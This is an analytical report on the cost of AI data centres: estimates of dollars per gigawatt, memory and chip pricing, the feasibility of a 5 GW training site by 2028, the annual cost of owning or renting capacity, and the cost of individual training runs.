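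The previous change of chip generation, from H100 to Blackwell, did not raise the cost of servers per gigawatt. Patel and Nishball's figures for a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips are more than $4 billion for servers and about 150 MW of power, which works out to at least $27 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure for GB200 servers, which use Blackwell chips, is $21 billion. The server cost per unit of computation fell by more than half, from over $40,000 per H100 to about $18,000 for the same peak speed with Blackwell, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the speed and power of Colossus 2.

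Gains in the speed of serving users can be much larger than gains in peak speed. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips produce 30 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per second on leading models as H100-generation chips did a year earlier. Some of that gain comes from better software, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of a training run.

Epoch AI's estimates rely on a flat trend in cost per watt, but Bernstein's figures suggest that Vera Rubin will cost more per watt. If so, Epoch AI's estimates for sites that open in 2027 will be too low.

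Other estimates from October 2026 also point to higher costs. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "each gigawatt data center is $50 billion", including land, power, the building and all the equipment. Huang was promoting a system that shortens installation, and a high price makes delay look costly, but Nvidia also knows what its customers pay. In 2025 Nvidia had estimated $50–60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein suspected was based on future chips.

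BofA Global Research, the research arm of Bank of America, estimates an average cost of $49 billion per gigawatt, according to CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028*. Its estimate for servers is $31.4 billion, about $10 billion more than Epoch AI's, while its estimate for networks is almost the same, so servers account for nearly all of the gap between the two totals. BofA estimates $57 billion per gigawatt for neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. It notes that sites with similar power can have very different budgets depending on their processors, cooling and networks, according to Infobae's *El gasto mundial en centros de datos se duplicará* (2026).

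The highest figure, $80 billion, comes from IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. The evidence for it is weak. A forum post by kenjackson quotes an article in which Krishna says this is what it takes "to fill up" a one-gigawatt data centre, but the quotation has no breakdown. If he meant a gigawatt drawn by the AI chips alone, Epoch AI's prices would give about $66 billion. BofA's neocloud price could reach $80 billion, but only if it is a price for facility power and if cooling and electrical losses add 40% to the IT power. Neither reading describes a typical hyperscaler's site.

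### Memory prices and chip makers' profits

Memory accounts for much of the rise in server prices. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Each AI chip contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor. Epoch AI found that HBM's share of the cost of chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. The rest of the server uses ordinary memory and flash storage.

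Morgan Stanley estimated the price of a Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a rack of GB300, the later version of Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Memory accounts for $2.0 million of the Vera Rubin price. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* puts the increase in memory cost at 435%, which implies about $370,000 for the older rack. At Bernstein's rack counts, the memory for 1 GW of facility power would rise from about $2 billion to $7 billion. Part of that increase pays for more memory per rack rather than higher prices.

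Morgan Stanley's $2.0 million probably leaves out HBM, because HBM comes as part of the chips. Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 per Rubin chip, so the 72 chips in a rack account for about half of the rack's price. Bernstein expects the newest HBM to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, three times as much as before, and Zafar reports that Bernstein expects Nvidia to pass the increase on. That may explain why Bernstein's estimate for a rack is $1.3 million higher than Morgan Stanley's.

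Nvidia's pricing can magnify these increases. Its gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 70%. If Nvidia keeps that percentage, each extra dollar it spends on parts adds $3.33 to the price. Bernstein estimated that memory makers received $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt of GB200 racks. Tripling that amount would add $2–2.4 billion per gigawatt if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, and about $7–8 billion if it kept its 70% margin.

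*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of total spending on a GB200 data centre, or $10 billion of Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt. Companies can avoid part of that by designing their own chips, as Google and Amazon do. Bernstein found that with a supplier's margin of about 50%, the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks, which is equivalent to saving 16% per rack. Bernstein also gives the saving as about 19% of the total. By either estimate, a custom-chip site costs roughly $6 billion less per gigawatt. The saving is smaller than Nvidia's profit because the makers of custom chips also take a profit, and the buildings and cooling cost the same.

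Microsoft planned in April to spend $190 billion in 2026. Amy Hood attributed $25 billion of that to higher component prices, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report, 聯合新聞網's *微軟財報／雲端營收成長40% 估今年資本支出1,900億美元因記憶體猛漲*. The same purchases would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so Microsoft's money bought about 13% less. If the whole increase fell on short-lived equipment, which made up about two thirds of its capex in the June quarter, equipment prices rose by about a quarter. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, $25 billion would have built about two thirds of a gigawatt.

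Microsoft later cut its guidance for other reasons. In October, Hood still named memory and storage costs as a reason for rising spending, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* (in Chinese). Companies that set their budgets in dollars will therefore get fewer gigawatts than the same money would have bought in 2025.

### A range for the cost of one gigawatt

The table converts the main estimates to IT power, assuming that facility power is 1.2 times as large. Where it is unclear whether an estimate's gigawatt means IT power or facility power, the last column allows for both.

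| Estimate | Per gigawatt, as published | Gigawatt of | Per gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, site near Abilene | $30 billion | unclear | $30–36 billion |
| Epoch AI, GB200 | $38 billion | IT power | $38 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200 | $35 billion | facility power | $42 billion |
| Loynds, hyperscalers | $45–55 billion | unclear | $45–66 billion |
| BofA, average site | $49 billion | unclear | $49–59 billion |
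| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $47 billion | facility power | $56 billion |
| Nvidia, 2026 | $50 billion | probably facility power | $60 billion |

A reasonable low estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, for a site with GB200 racks and a grid connection at early 2026 prices. Few new sites will be that cheap, since buyers are moving to newer chips.

The central figure is $50 billion per gigawatt, below the $56 billion for Vera Rubin because some large sites will use custom chips. Taking 16–19% off the Vera Rubin figure gives about $46 billion for a custom-chip site, and a mix of the two kinds of site averages close to $50 billion.

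The high figure, $60 billion, is Huang's estimate converted to IT power. It would suit a Vera Rubin site with its own power plant, or one whose owner bought memory at the prices Bernstein expects for 2027. If a site's size is given as facility power, the three figures become about $32 billion, $42 billion and $50 billion.

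## What five gigawatts costs, and whether it can be built by 2028

By Nesov's figures, the power of the largest training systems grew about sixfold every two years between 2022 and 2026, and their computing speed about twelvefold. Another sixfold increase in power would bring them to 5 to 6 GW in 2028.

*Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* (Bye, 2025) cites reports that Microsoft and OpenAI wanted a site of 1 to 5 GW for 2028, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched the White House on several sites of up to 5 GW each. It also cites an Epoch AI forecast that large training runs would need 6 GW by 2030. Such a run would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 50 times what Abilene could do in three and a half months.

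In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, two more doublings from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW would bring the record to 5 GW in about July 2028.

### Estimates of the total

Five gigawatts of IT power would cost $190 billion, $250 billion or $300 billion, which is five times the low, central and high figures for one gigawatt. If a company's 5 GW means total facility power, the cost would be about $160 billion, $210 billion or $250 billion.

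Bye's early estimate for five gigawatts was $150 billion. It assumes $10 billion per gigawatt for the data centre without chips, based on $1 billion for 100 MW, and about $20 billion per gigawatt for chips. Both inputs now look low. Epoch AI's figures for a site with GB200 racks are $12 billion and $26 billion per gigawatt, and Vera Rubin hardware costs more.

Nesov, also in 2025, estimated $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing hardware ($28 billion per gigawatt) and $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. He expected each new generation of chips to do about twice as much work for roughly the same money, so the hardware for a 5 GW system would cost about the same whichever generation it used.

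Nesov's $60 billion for the buildings, power and cooling of a 5 GW system is a guess between two figures, both based on the $15 billion that Abilene's site cost without its chips. The site would cost about $70 billion if cost follows power, but about $30 billion if it follows floor area. The second figure is lower because he expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra racks, due in 2028, to draw 600 kilowatts each, compared with 130 for the racks of 2025, so a 5 GW system would need only about twice the floor area of a 1 GW system from 2026.

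Newer prices are above both parts of Nesov's estimate, and the gap is larger for the site than for the computers. For five gigawatts, Bernstein's numbers for a Vera Rubin site come to $160 billion for the computers and $75 billion for everything else, which is slightly above the top of Nesov's range. Denser racks save floor space, but they need just as much cooling and electrical equipment per gigawatt.

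| Estimate for 5 GW | Computing hardware | Buildings, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bye, 2025 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion |
| Epoch AI's rate for GB200, IT power | $130 billion | $60 billion | $190 billion |
| Nesov, 2025 | $140 billion | $60 billion | $200 billion |
| Bernstein's rate for Vera Rubin, facility power | $160 billion | $75 billion | $235 billion |
| Central figure, IT power | not split | not split | $250 billion |

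Stargate is the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reports the companies' own figure of more than $400 billion for 7 GW over three years. That is at least $57 billion per gigawatt, or $285 billion for five.

### What does not grow in proportion

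Multiplying the cost of a 1 GW site by five understates the cost of power, because a 1 GW site can sometimes buy its electricity from the existing grid, while a 5 GW site needs new power stations. For Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants and has proposed seven more. WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026) puts the first three, with a transmission line, at $4.36 billion. The Lens' *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026) gives an initial price of more than $15 billion for the other seven, with batteries and more lines. Together that is about $4 billion per gigawatt for a 5 GW campus, more than Epoch AI allows for substations, outside cables and land combined.

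Much of this money may never appear in Meta's capital spending, because Entergy builds the plants and Meta pays under a 15-year contract. The cost is also hard to predict. The forecast for one of the first three plants has risen 63%, to $1.755 billion, which Entergy attributed to ground conditions and more expensive labour and equipment. The other two plants and the line are below their first estimates, so the whole project is only 10% over its original estimate.

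Land costs little, but a large site can make the network more expensive. Meta started with 2,250 acres in Louisiana and has added 1,400, according to Fortune (2026), for a total of about 15 square kilometres. Many links across a campus that size would be longer than 2 kilometres, and Patel and Nishball found that the price of a link rises more than tenfold beyond that distance. A larger cluster can also need an extra layer of switches. If networks cost twice as much per gigawatt as Epoch AI assumes, a 5 GW system would cost another $25 billion, or about 10% of the central estimate. Denser racks would offset some of this, since 5 GW of Rubin Ultra would need only about 8,300 racks, compared with roughly 5,600 at Abilene.

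Buying that many chips at once would probably not earn a discount. At Bernstein's prices, the computing hardware for 5 GW of IT power costs about $190 billion. TrendForce expects AI server sales of about $920 billion in 2027, so a company that bought everything in that year would take about a fifth of the world's supply. Memory makers are already raising prices, so an order that large is more likely to push prices up further or be delayed. A builder can avoid some of this by filling the site in stages, but would finish later.

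### The largest sites

Epoch AI's list includes planned sites only once construction has started. The largest project on it will have 2,263 MW of IT power when complete. The costs below are Epoch AI's estimates and include chips. Those estimates don't cover New Mexico, so its cost is calculated in proportion to its power.

| Site | Chip owner | User | IT power now | Planned IT power | Expected completion | Cost when complete |
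|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | February 2027 | $58.0 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | March 2028 | $72.9 billion |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW | November 2026 | $31.2 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | May 2028 | $85.7 billion |
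| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | none | 1,632 MW | January 2028 | $61.8 billion |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | none | 1,750 MW | late 2028 | about $66 billion |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | none | 1,400 MW | late 2028 | $53.0 billion |

Colossus 2 is the largest site now, but three companies share it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes SpaceX's share-sale prospectus, which describes a first group of about 110,000 chips drawing 210 MW and a "second cluster" of 110,000 drawing 220 MW. A later phase added at least 220,000 chips. Unless SpaceXAI has connected these groups of chips and keeps the other users off them, its largest training run there uses far less than 1.2 GW.

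Amazon built its New Carlisle campus solely for Anthropic (Epoch AI, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*), which uses it for more than training. The campus is part of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to supply Anthropic with computing. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and that Rainier spanned three states. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists a Mississippi campus as another likely part of Rainier, with 284 MW in July 2026 and 683 MW planned.

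Abilene serves only OpenAI, and Epoch AI says it should host the company's largest cluster. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW of facility power but moved the added capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites are the clearest example of data centres designed for single training runs. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026), by a former designer of Microsoft's AI clusters, describes a Fairwater machine as a 450 MW system that joins hundreds of thousands of chips on one network for synchronised training. That is close to the power of the first Wisconsin building, which needs 369 MW for IT equipment and about 440 MW with cooling. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the cost of the second site, in Atlanta, at about $24.1 billion. Both sites probably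 train models for OpenAI.

Microsoft has replaced its original plan for the Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW of facility power by late 2027, but the new plan comes to about 2.7 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* shows workers grading land in May 2026 for nine more buildings, which it expects to open together in May 2028.

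Only Hyperion has an official target of 5 GW. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives the campus 5 GW of IT capacity and calls Hyperion Meta's largest training cluster, though the cluster may be smaller than the campus. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* found no concrete evidence by September 2026 that Meta would reach 5 GW at this site alone, and projected 1,632 MW in the site's first phase. Meta's electricity plans do fit 5 GW. They include ten 754 MW plants, which total 7.5 GW, and a campus with 5 GW of IT power would need about 6 GW in all, plus a reserve for breakdowns.

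Amazon has filed plans for a data center campus at Homer City, Pennsylvania, next to a new 4.5 GW gas plant (TechRadar, *AWS is building a massive 36-building, 1,100-acre data center campus in Pennsylvania*). More than 1 GW of the plant's output would go to the public grid, and Amazon doesn't expect to finish the campus until June 2036.

Companies' own cost figures for these sites mostly leave out the chips. Meta's "more than $50 billion" for 5 GW is about $10 billion per gigawatt, roughly the price of the buildings and their equipment. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives a stated cost of $11 billion for Amazon's New Carlisle campus, about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for the finished site. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* gives Microsoft's figure for its first Wisconsin facility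 as $3.3 billion, while Epoch AI puts it at $14.0 billion.

### Linking sites into one system

A company without a 5 GW site could still link several smaller ones. In a large training run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every batch, the groups combine their gradients, which are the corrections to each parameter. No group can start the next batch until it has the combined gradients, so the link between sites has to carry about as much data as the model contains, once per batch.

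Nesov estimated the bandwidth needed by a 2 GW system of Rubin chips. He assumed a model of 80 terabytes, which would fit comfortably in the memory of one of the largest racks planned for 2028. Each of the system's 9,000 racks would take about 2.7 seconds to process a passage of 32,000 tokens. Moving 80 terabytes in that time takes about 240 terabits per second, or 500 to 2,000 if the system stores the averaged gradients more precisely. One pair of optical fibres carries perhaps 30 to 70 terabits per second, so the link needs between 4 and 70 pairs, and overland cables hold hundreds.

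Exchanging data between the two halves of the system would take as long as the computation, so the chips would stand idle half the time unless the lab used larger batches. Nesov's batch is already about 300 million tokens, against 16 million for Meta's Llama 3 405B. The bandwidth needed depends on the size of the model and the time per batch, not the number of chips, so two halves of a 5 GW system would need about the same link as two halves of a 2 GW system training a model of the same size. Distance matters less, because a signal crosses 600 kilometres of fibre in about 3 milliseconds. Getting the fibre at short notice is more difficult, though less so for an established cloud company building near its older data centres.

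Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, needs much less bandwidth between sites because each site can generate attempts independently.

Several companies are already preparing links of this kind. Lockwood quotes Microsoft as saying that Fairwater is for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several campuses as a growing focus of the industry and cites Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. OpenAI's Shackelford site is 20 kilometres from Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. If linked, the two sites would have about 2.2 GW of IT power.

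### Physical limits on 2028

Electricity is the tightest limit for a single 5 GW site. Bye notes that Epoch AI expected all of Northern Virginia, the largest American market, to add about 5 GW for data centres by 2030, so one such site would need about as much power as the whole region was expected to add. New transmission lines typically take about ten years. One between Kansas and Indiana had stalled for over a decade because some of the 1,700 landowners held out. Entergy faces a similar problem on a smaller scale at Hyperion. WWNO reports that by November 2026 it had acquired 41 of the 320 strips of land it needs for a power line, and had asked a court to make the owners of 14 others give up rights to theirs.

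Developers avoid the grid by generating their own power. At least three of the seven Stargate sites in the United States will burn gas on site, and SpaceXAI put its turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly for faster approval. Small turbines can be delivered quickly, but 5 GW needs something closer to a conventional power station. Bye cites a 3.6 GW gas plant in Florida that took five years to complete after getting its permit, and only one other plant of similar size had been built in 25 years.

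Hyperion's gas plants give the best available estimate of when one site could reach 5 GW. Louisiana's utility regulator approved the first three in August 2025, and Epoch AI assumes they will be ready when the site opens in January 2028, 29 months later. Entergy will seek approval for the other seven in December 2026. At the same pace, they would start up around May 2029, though building seven plants at once may well take longer than building three. One of the plan's opponents, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has written about it in The Lens, is appealing a decision that let Meta withhold documents on how much electricity the campus will use.

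Chips depend on two scarce inputs, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor. Bye expected both to limit production but not to be the main obstacle, because Epoch AI's central forecast was that the industry would make 100 million H100-equivalents (each the computing speed of one H100) by 2030. At Hyperion's ratio of speed to power, 5 GW needs about 13 million, which is about 13% of that forecast but about 60% of all the AI computing capacity sold up to the end of 2025. The forecast ranged from 20 million to 400 million. The sixfold rise in memory prices since then suggests that memory has become a tighter limit than Bye expected.

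New racks can also arrive late, as some of Microsoft's contracted chips did in 2026, or work badly at first. At the end of October, Epoch AI lowered its forecast of Rubin chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 325,400 to 196,800 and added 202,000 of the older B300 (*AI data centers updates*). The log gives no reason, but slower Rubin deliveries would explain the change. Lockwood, who supported a very large training run at Microsoft, recalls that first-production chips and network parts failed in ways no test had caught, so specialists had to watch the run around the clock. Nesov's floor plan for 2028 depends on Rubin Ultra. If those chips are late, a builder would have to use Vera Rubin racks, which draw about 230 kilowatts each by Bernstein's count, and would need more than twice as many.

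Construction takes one to four years to reach the first gigawatt of facility power. Based on the dates on Epoch AI's site pages, Colossus 2 reached it in under 16 months from land clearing, New Carlisle in about 25 and Abilene in about 29. Crusoe plans a similar schedule for a much smaller project, starting in January 2027 and opening the first building in May 2029, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*.

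Forecasts for these sites have tended to be too early. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. With a 20% allowance for cooling and losses, New Carlisle passed that level in March, two months late, Colossus 2 by June, up to four months late, and Abilene around November, also four months late. Meta's Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI had called borderline, were still below it in late November. Some of the apparent delay may come from changes in Epoch AI's estimates rather than from slow building. Its cooling model can differ from other evidence by a factor of up to 1.5, according to the notes to its construction timelines.

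### Will 5 GW slip to 2029 or later?

A single 5 GW campus almost certainly won't be finished by 2028. It would have to be well under construction now, and the largest campus in Epoch AI's list will reach less than half that size. The ten-month trend would put the record at about 4.3 GW in May 2028, which that campus would also miss. Epoch AI estimates that its data cover only 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, but a project that much larger than any other would be hard to miss on satellite pictures. Better chips don't close the gap, because Nesov put the trend for 2028 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, and Fairwater Wisconsin would have 4.5 million when finished.

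Nesov reached the same conclusion in 2025 from the Stargate announcements. The 7 GW was spread over many sites, and he reasoned that a company planning much larger training runs would build larger individual sites to keep its options open. He expected the largest systems of 2027 and 2028 to use about 2 GW, close to the size of those now under construction. At the central price, a system the size of Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $113 billion.

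Labs may also have less use for one enormous machine than they expected in 2023. In a talk he calls part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial, Lockwood argues that sites such as Fairwater are mostly sunk cost. In his account, OpenAI used a giant cluster to train a model that cost 15 times as much per token as its mainstream one, and withdrew it within months of its release in February 2025, while a reasoning model probably trained on an older and smaller machine did better. Lockwood also looked at a couple of dozen production runs and found developers training moderately sized models in hours or days, though he doesn't say whether any of the runs came from the leading labs. He adds that a large system can still be useful because ten times the chips can turn a month of training into three days, so a lab finds out sooner if a run has failed. Microsoft is working on nine more buildings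 in Wisconsin, which suggests that it still sees a use for large sites.

The case for 2028 depends on linking several sites. By the end of that year OpenAI should have Abilene, Shackelford, New Mexico and a fourth site in Milam County, Texas, with a total of 6.6 GW of facility power, or about 4.8 GW of IT power. Nesov's arithmetic suggests that fibre could join them, and Fairwater shows that Microsoft is designing for training across linked sites. But three of the four sites are due to be completed in the last quarter of 2028, so a delay like those of 2026 would push the full system into 2029. OpenAI would also have to devote all four sites to the training run while it lasted.

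## What using a training system costs, and how long its chips last

A training system has an up-front cost, an annual cost of use and a cost for each run. The largest of these can be ten or twenty times the smallest. The up-front cost is everything the owner pays to build and equip the system. The annual cost is that sum spread over the life of the equipment, plus running costs. For a tenant, it is the yearly rent. The cost of one run is the share of the annual cost for the months the run takes.

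In Nesov's round-number example, a system of 100,000 H100 chips costs about $5 billion to build, and using it for three months, enough for one large training run, costs about $500 million. Both figures fit other evidence. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* puts the cost of an eight-chip H100 server at about $250,000 for a hyperscaler, including storage and networking, so 12,500 servers cost about $3.1 billion. A 150 MW building adds $1.8 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $12 billion per gigawatt. The $500 million is about $2.30 per chip per hour, close to the market rent in early 2026.

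Before a $500 million training run can start, somebody has to raise $5 billion for the whole system, because all 100,000 chips and the network that joins them have to work together for the full three months. Ten thousand chips could do the same amount of computing in two and a half years, but on the trend since 2022 the leading systems would by then be more than twelve times as fast. Few owners will rent out a system of that size for only three months, so the lab usually has to promise several years of payments. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a market in which labs take clusters of 50 or 100 MW and more on contracts of four to five years. Cloud companies like these contracts because lenders will finance hardware that already has a paying tenant.

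For the other nine months of the year, the lab uses the chips for smaller experiments and for answering users' requests, or rents them out. One giant site is not ideal for serving users, since it is far from most of them.

A fleet can cost far more relative to a single training run than in Nesov's example. The Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous for a model whose training run cost about $6 million at rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the servers behind the model cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shared these servers with the investment fund High-Flyer, and they were also used for trading, research and answering users' requests.

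### Turning an up-front cost into an annual one

The capital recovery factor is the share of a purchase price that an owner must earn each year to get the money back with a return:

capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the cost of capital, meaning the yearly return that lenders and shareholders expect, and n is the asset's life in years. If r is 9% and n is 5, then 1.09^−5 is 0.65 and the factor is 0.09 / 0.35, or about 0.257. An owner who pays $1 billion for servers must earn $257 million a year from them for five years, after running costs. Of that, $200 million is the price divided by five, and $57 million is the return on the money tied up in the servers.

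In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, the 24% for equipment and the 13% for the building are capital recovery factors. A cost of capital of about 9% reproduces both, with a life of 5.5 years for the equipment and 14 years for the building. The calculation for the $38 billion site is then:

- equipment: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion a year
- building, land and grid connection: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion a year
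- running costs: $0.9 billion a year

That comes to $8.7 billion, slightly above Epoch AI's own $8.5 billion, partly because Epoch AI treats land separately as an asset that doesn't wear out. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the running costs, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average draw of 71% of full power. The rest is maintenance, staff, taxes and water. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the annual cost by only about 7%.

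How long the equipment lasts matters much more. Epoch AI finds that the annual cost would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. The table gives the formula's results for other equipment lifetimes, for Epoch AI's $38 billion site and for the central estimate of $50 billion, assuming a 9% cost of capital and the same split between equipment and building. The formula is simplified and gives slightly higher costs than Epoch AI's calculation.

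| Life of equipment | Share of its price to recover each year | Annual cost, $38 billion site | Annual cost, $50 billion site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 57% | $17.2 billion | $22.3 billion |
| 3 years | 40% | $12.7 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 4 years | 31% | $10.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| 5 years | 26% | $9.1 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 6 years | 22% | $8.2 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 7 years | 20% | $7.6 billion | $9.7 billion |

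Interest rates affect the annual cost less than the equipment's lifespan does. In the financing of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic, Epoch AI found that lenders charged 5.75% on debt backed by Broadcom and 8.5% on debt that wasn't. On $26 billion of equipment with a five-year life, moving from the lower rate to the higher one adds about $0.5 billion a year, while cutting the life to four years adds $1.3 billion a year.

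The same deal gives a rough check on the annual cost, because Anthropic's payments have to cover the debt. Repaying $34.5 billion at about 6% over the five-year lease takes $8.2 billion a year, for TPU systems of somewhat more than 1 GW. The five data-centre projects total 1.43 GW and have $15.2 billion of loans. One of them pays 7.75% interest and has a ten-year lease. If all the loans carry that rate and run for ten years, they cost about $1.6 billion a year per gigawatt. With running costs, the total is up to $10.7 billion a year per gigawatt, before any profit for the companies in between.

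### What tenants pay

Tenants on long contracts pay roughly $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year. Nesov's *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* estimates the price of a gigawatt from the owner's costs. The computing hardware costs $30–35 billion, or $6–7 billion a year over five years. Buildings, cooling and power equipment add $1–2 billion a year, and operating expenses add $2.0–2.5 billion. The total is $9–11 billion a year, so a five-year contract has to bring in at least $45–55 billion, and perhaps $55–65 billion with a profit for the cloud company.

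Most of that profit of about $10 billion is the return on capital that the recovery factor already includes. Nesov divides the hardware price by five, without interest. At 9% interest, the recovery factor would add about $9 billion over the contract.

News reports can therefore put the cost of the same gigawatt at $10 billion (the building, or one year's rent), $30 billion (the hardware), $45 billion (hardware and building) or $60 billion (the whole contract). By Nesov's figures, a $300 billion contract would buy about 5 GW for five years.

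Actual rents are close to Nesov's range. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) use what they call a conservative rent of $3 per chip-hour, or about $12 billion per gigawatt a year. They estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion.

| Arrangement | Per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Owner's cost, GB200 site (Epoch AI) | $8.5 billion |
| Five-year contract with profit (Nesov) | $11–13 billion |
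| Rent at $3 per chip-hour (Ontiveros and colleagues) | about $12 billion |
| OpenAI's rent from Microsoft (Ontiveros and colleagues) | about $14 billion |
| Anthropic's rent from SpaceX, either side can cancel | about $50 billion |

Newer equipment explains much of the gap between the owner's $8.5 billion and the rents of $12–14 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the owner's cost is $10.5–11.7 billion a year if the equipment lasts five or six years. The remaining few billion dollars cover the cloud company's profit beyond its cost of capital and the risk that the chips will earn little after the contract ends. Smaller cloud companies also pay more to borrow than Amazon or Microsoft.

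Rents at these levels would repay the whole up-front cost in about three to four and a half years, before interest.

Labs pay far more for capacity they can use immediately and give up at short notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. *The Warring States Period Frontier Labs Edition* puts the capacity at 300 MW and 220,000 chips, which works out to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, or about $7.80 per chip-hour. It estimates that Alphabet pays SpaceX about $74 billion per gigawatt a year for 110,000 chips.

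*Meta Compute* (Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026) argues that few companies can make such an offer. Smaller cloud companies need tenants on long contracts before they can borrow, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have better uses for their capacity. Labs can afford the price because a gigawatt of recent chips serving paying users can earn them over $100 billion a year, according to a simulation by Ontiveros and colleagues.

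Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At its full monthly fee, the SpaceX contract accounts for $3.75 billion of that, more than a third, although its 300 MW is less than a tenth of the capacity Anthropic expected to have in 2026. A lab is unlikely to pay such a high rent for a system's whole life, so the $10–15 billion range is the better guide to long-term costs.

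### The cost of one training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, modelled the cost of training runs in detail. They reasoned that chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and that a run should bear the value its chips lose while it lasts. From past improvements in computing per dollar, they set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. The calculation has two steps:

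value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

cost of run = value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. They then added the cost of electricity.

GPT-4 illustrates the method. Cottier and colleagues estimated that its chips, servers and network cost $800 million, or $32,000 per chip for 25,000 chips. If the A100 had been available for a year and a half when training began, each chip was then worth about $19,700. A 95-day run used about 6,500 chip-years, so it cost 6,500 × $19,700 × 0.32, or about $41 million. Their published figure is $40 million, a twentieth of the up-front cost.

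They also multiplied chip-hours by the prices cloud companies charged, and got costs about twice as high on average. Nesov's example has a similar gap. Using Epoch AI's recovery factors, the 100,000-chip system costs its owner about $1.1 billion a year, or about $280 million for three months, compared with $500 million at market rent.

Both methods cover only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the computing for GPT-4's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $90 million. For the four models they studied in detail, researchers' pay, including shares, was 29–49% of the total development cost. Their figures exclude the data-centre building.

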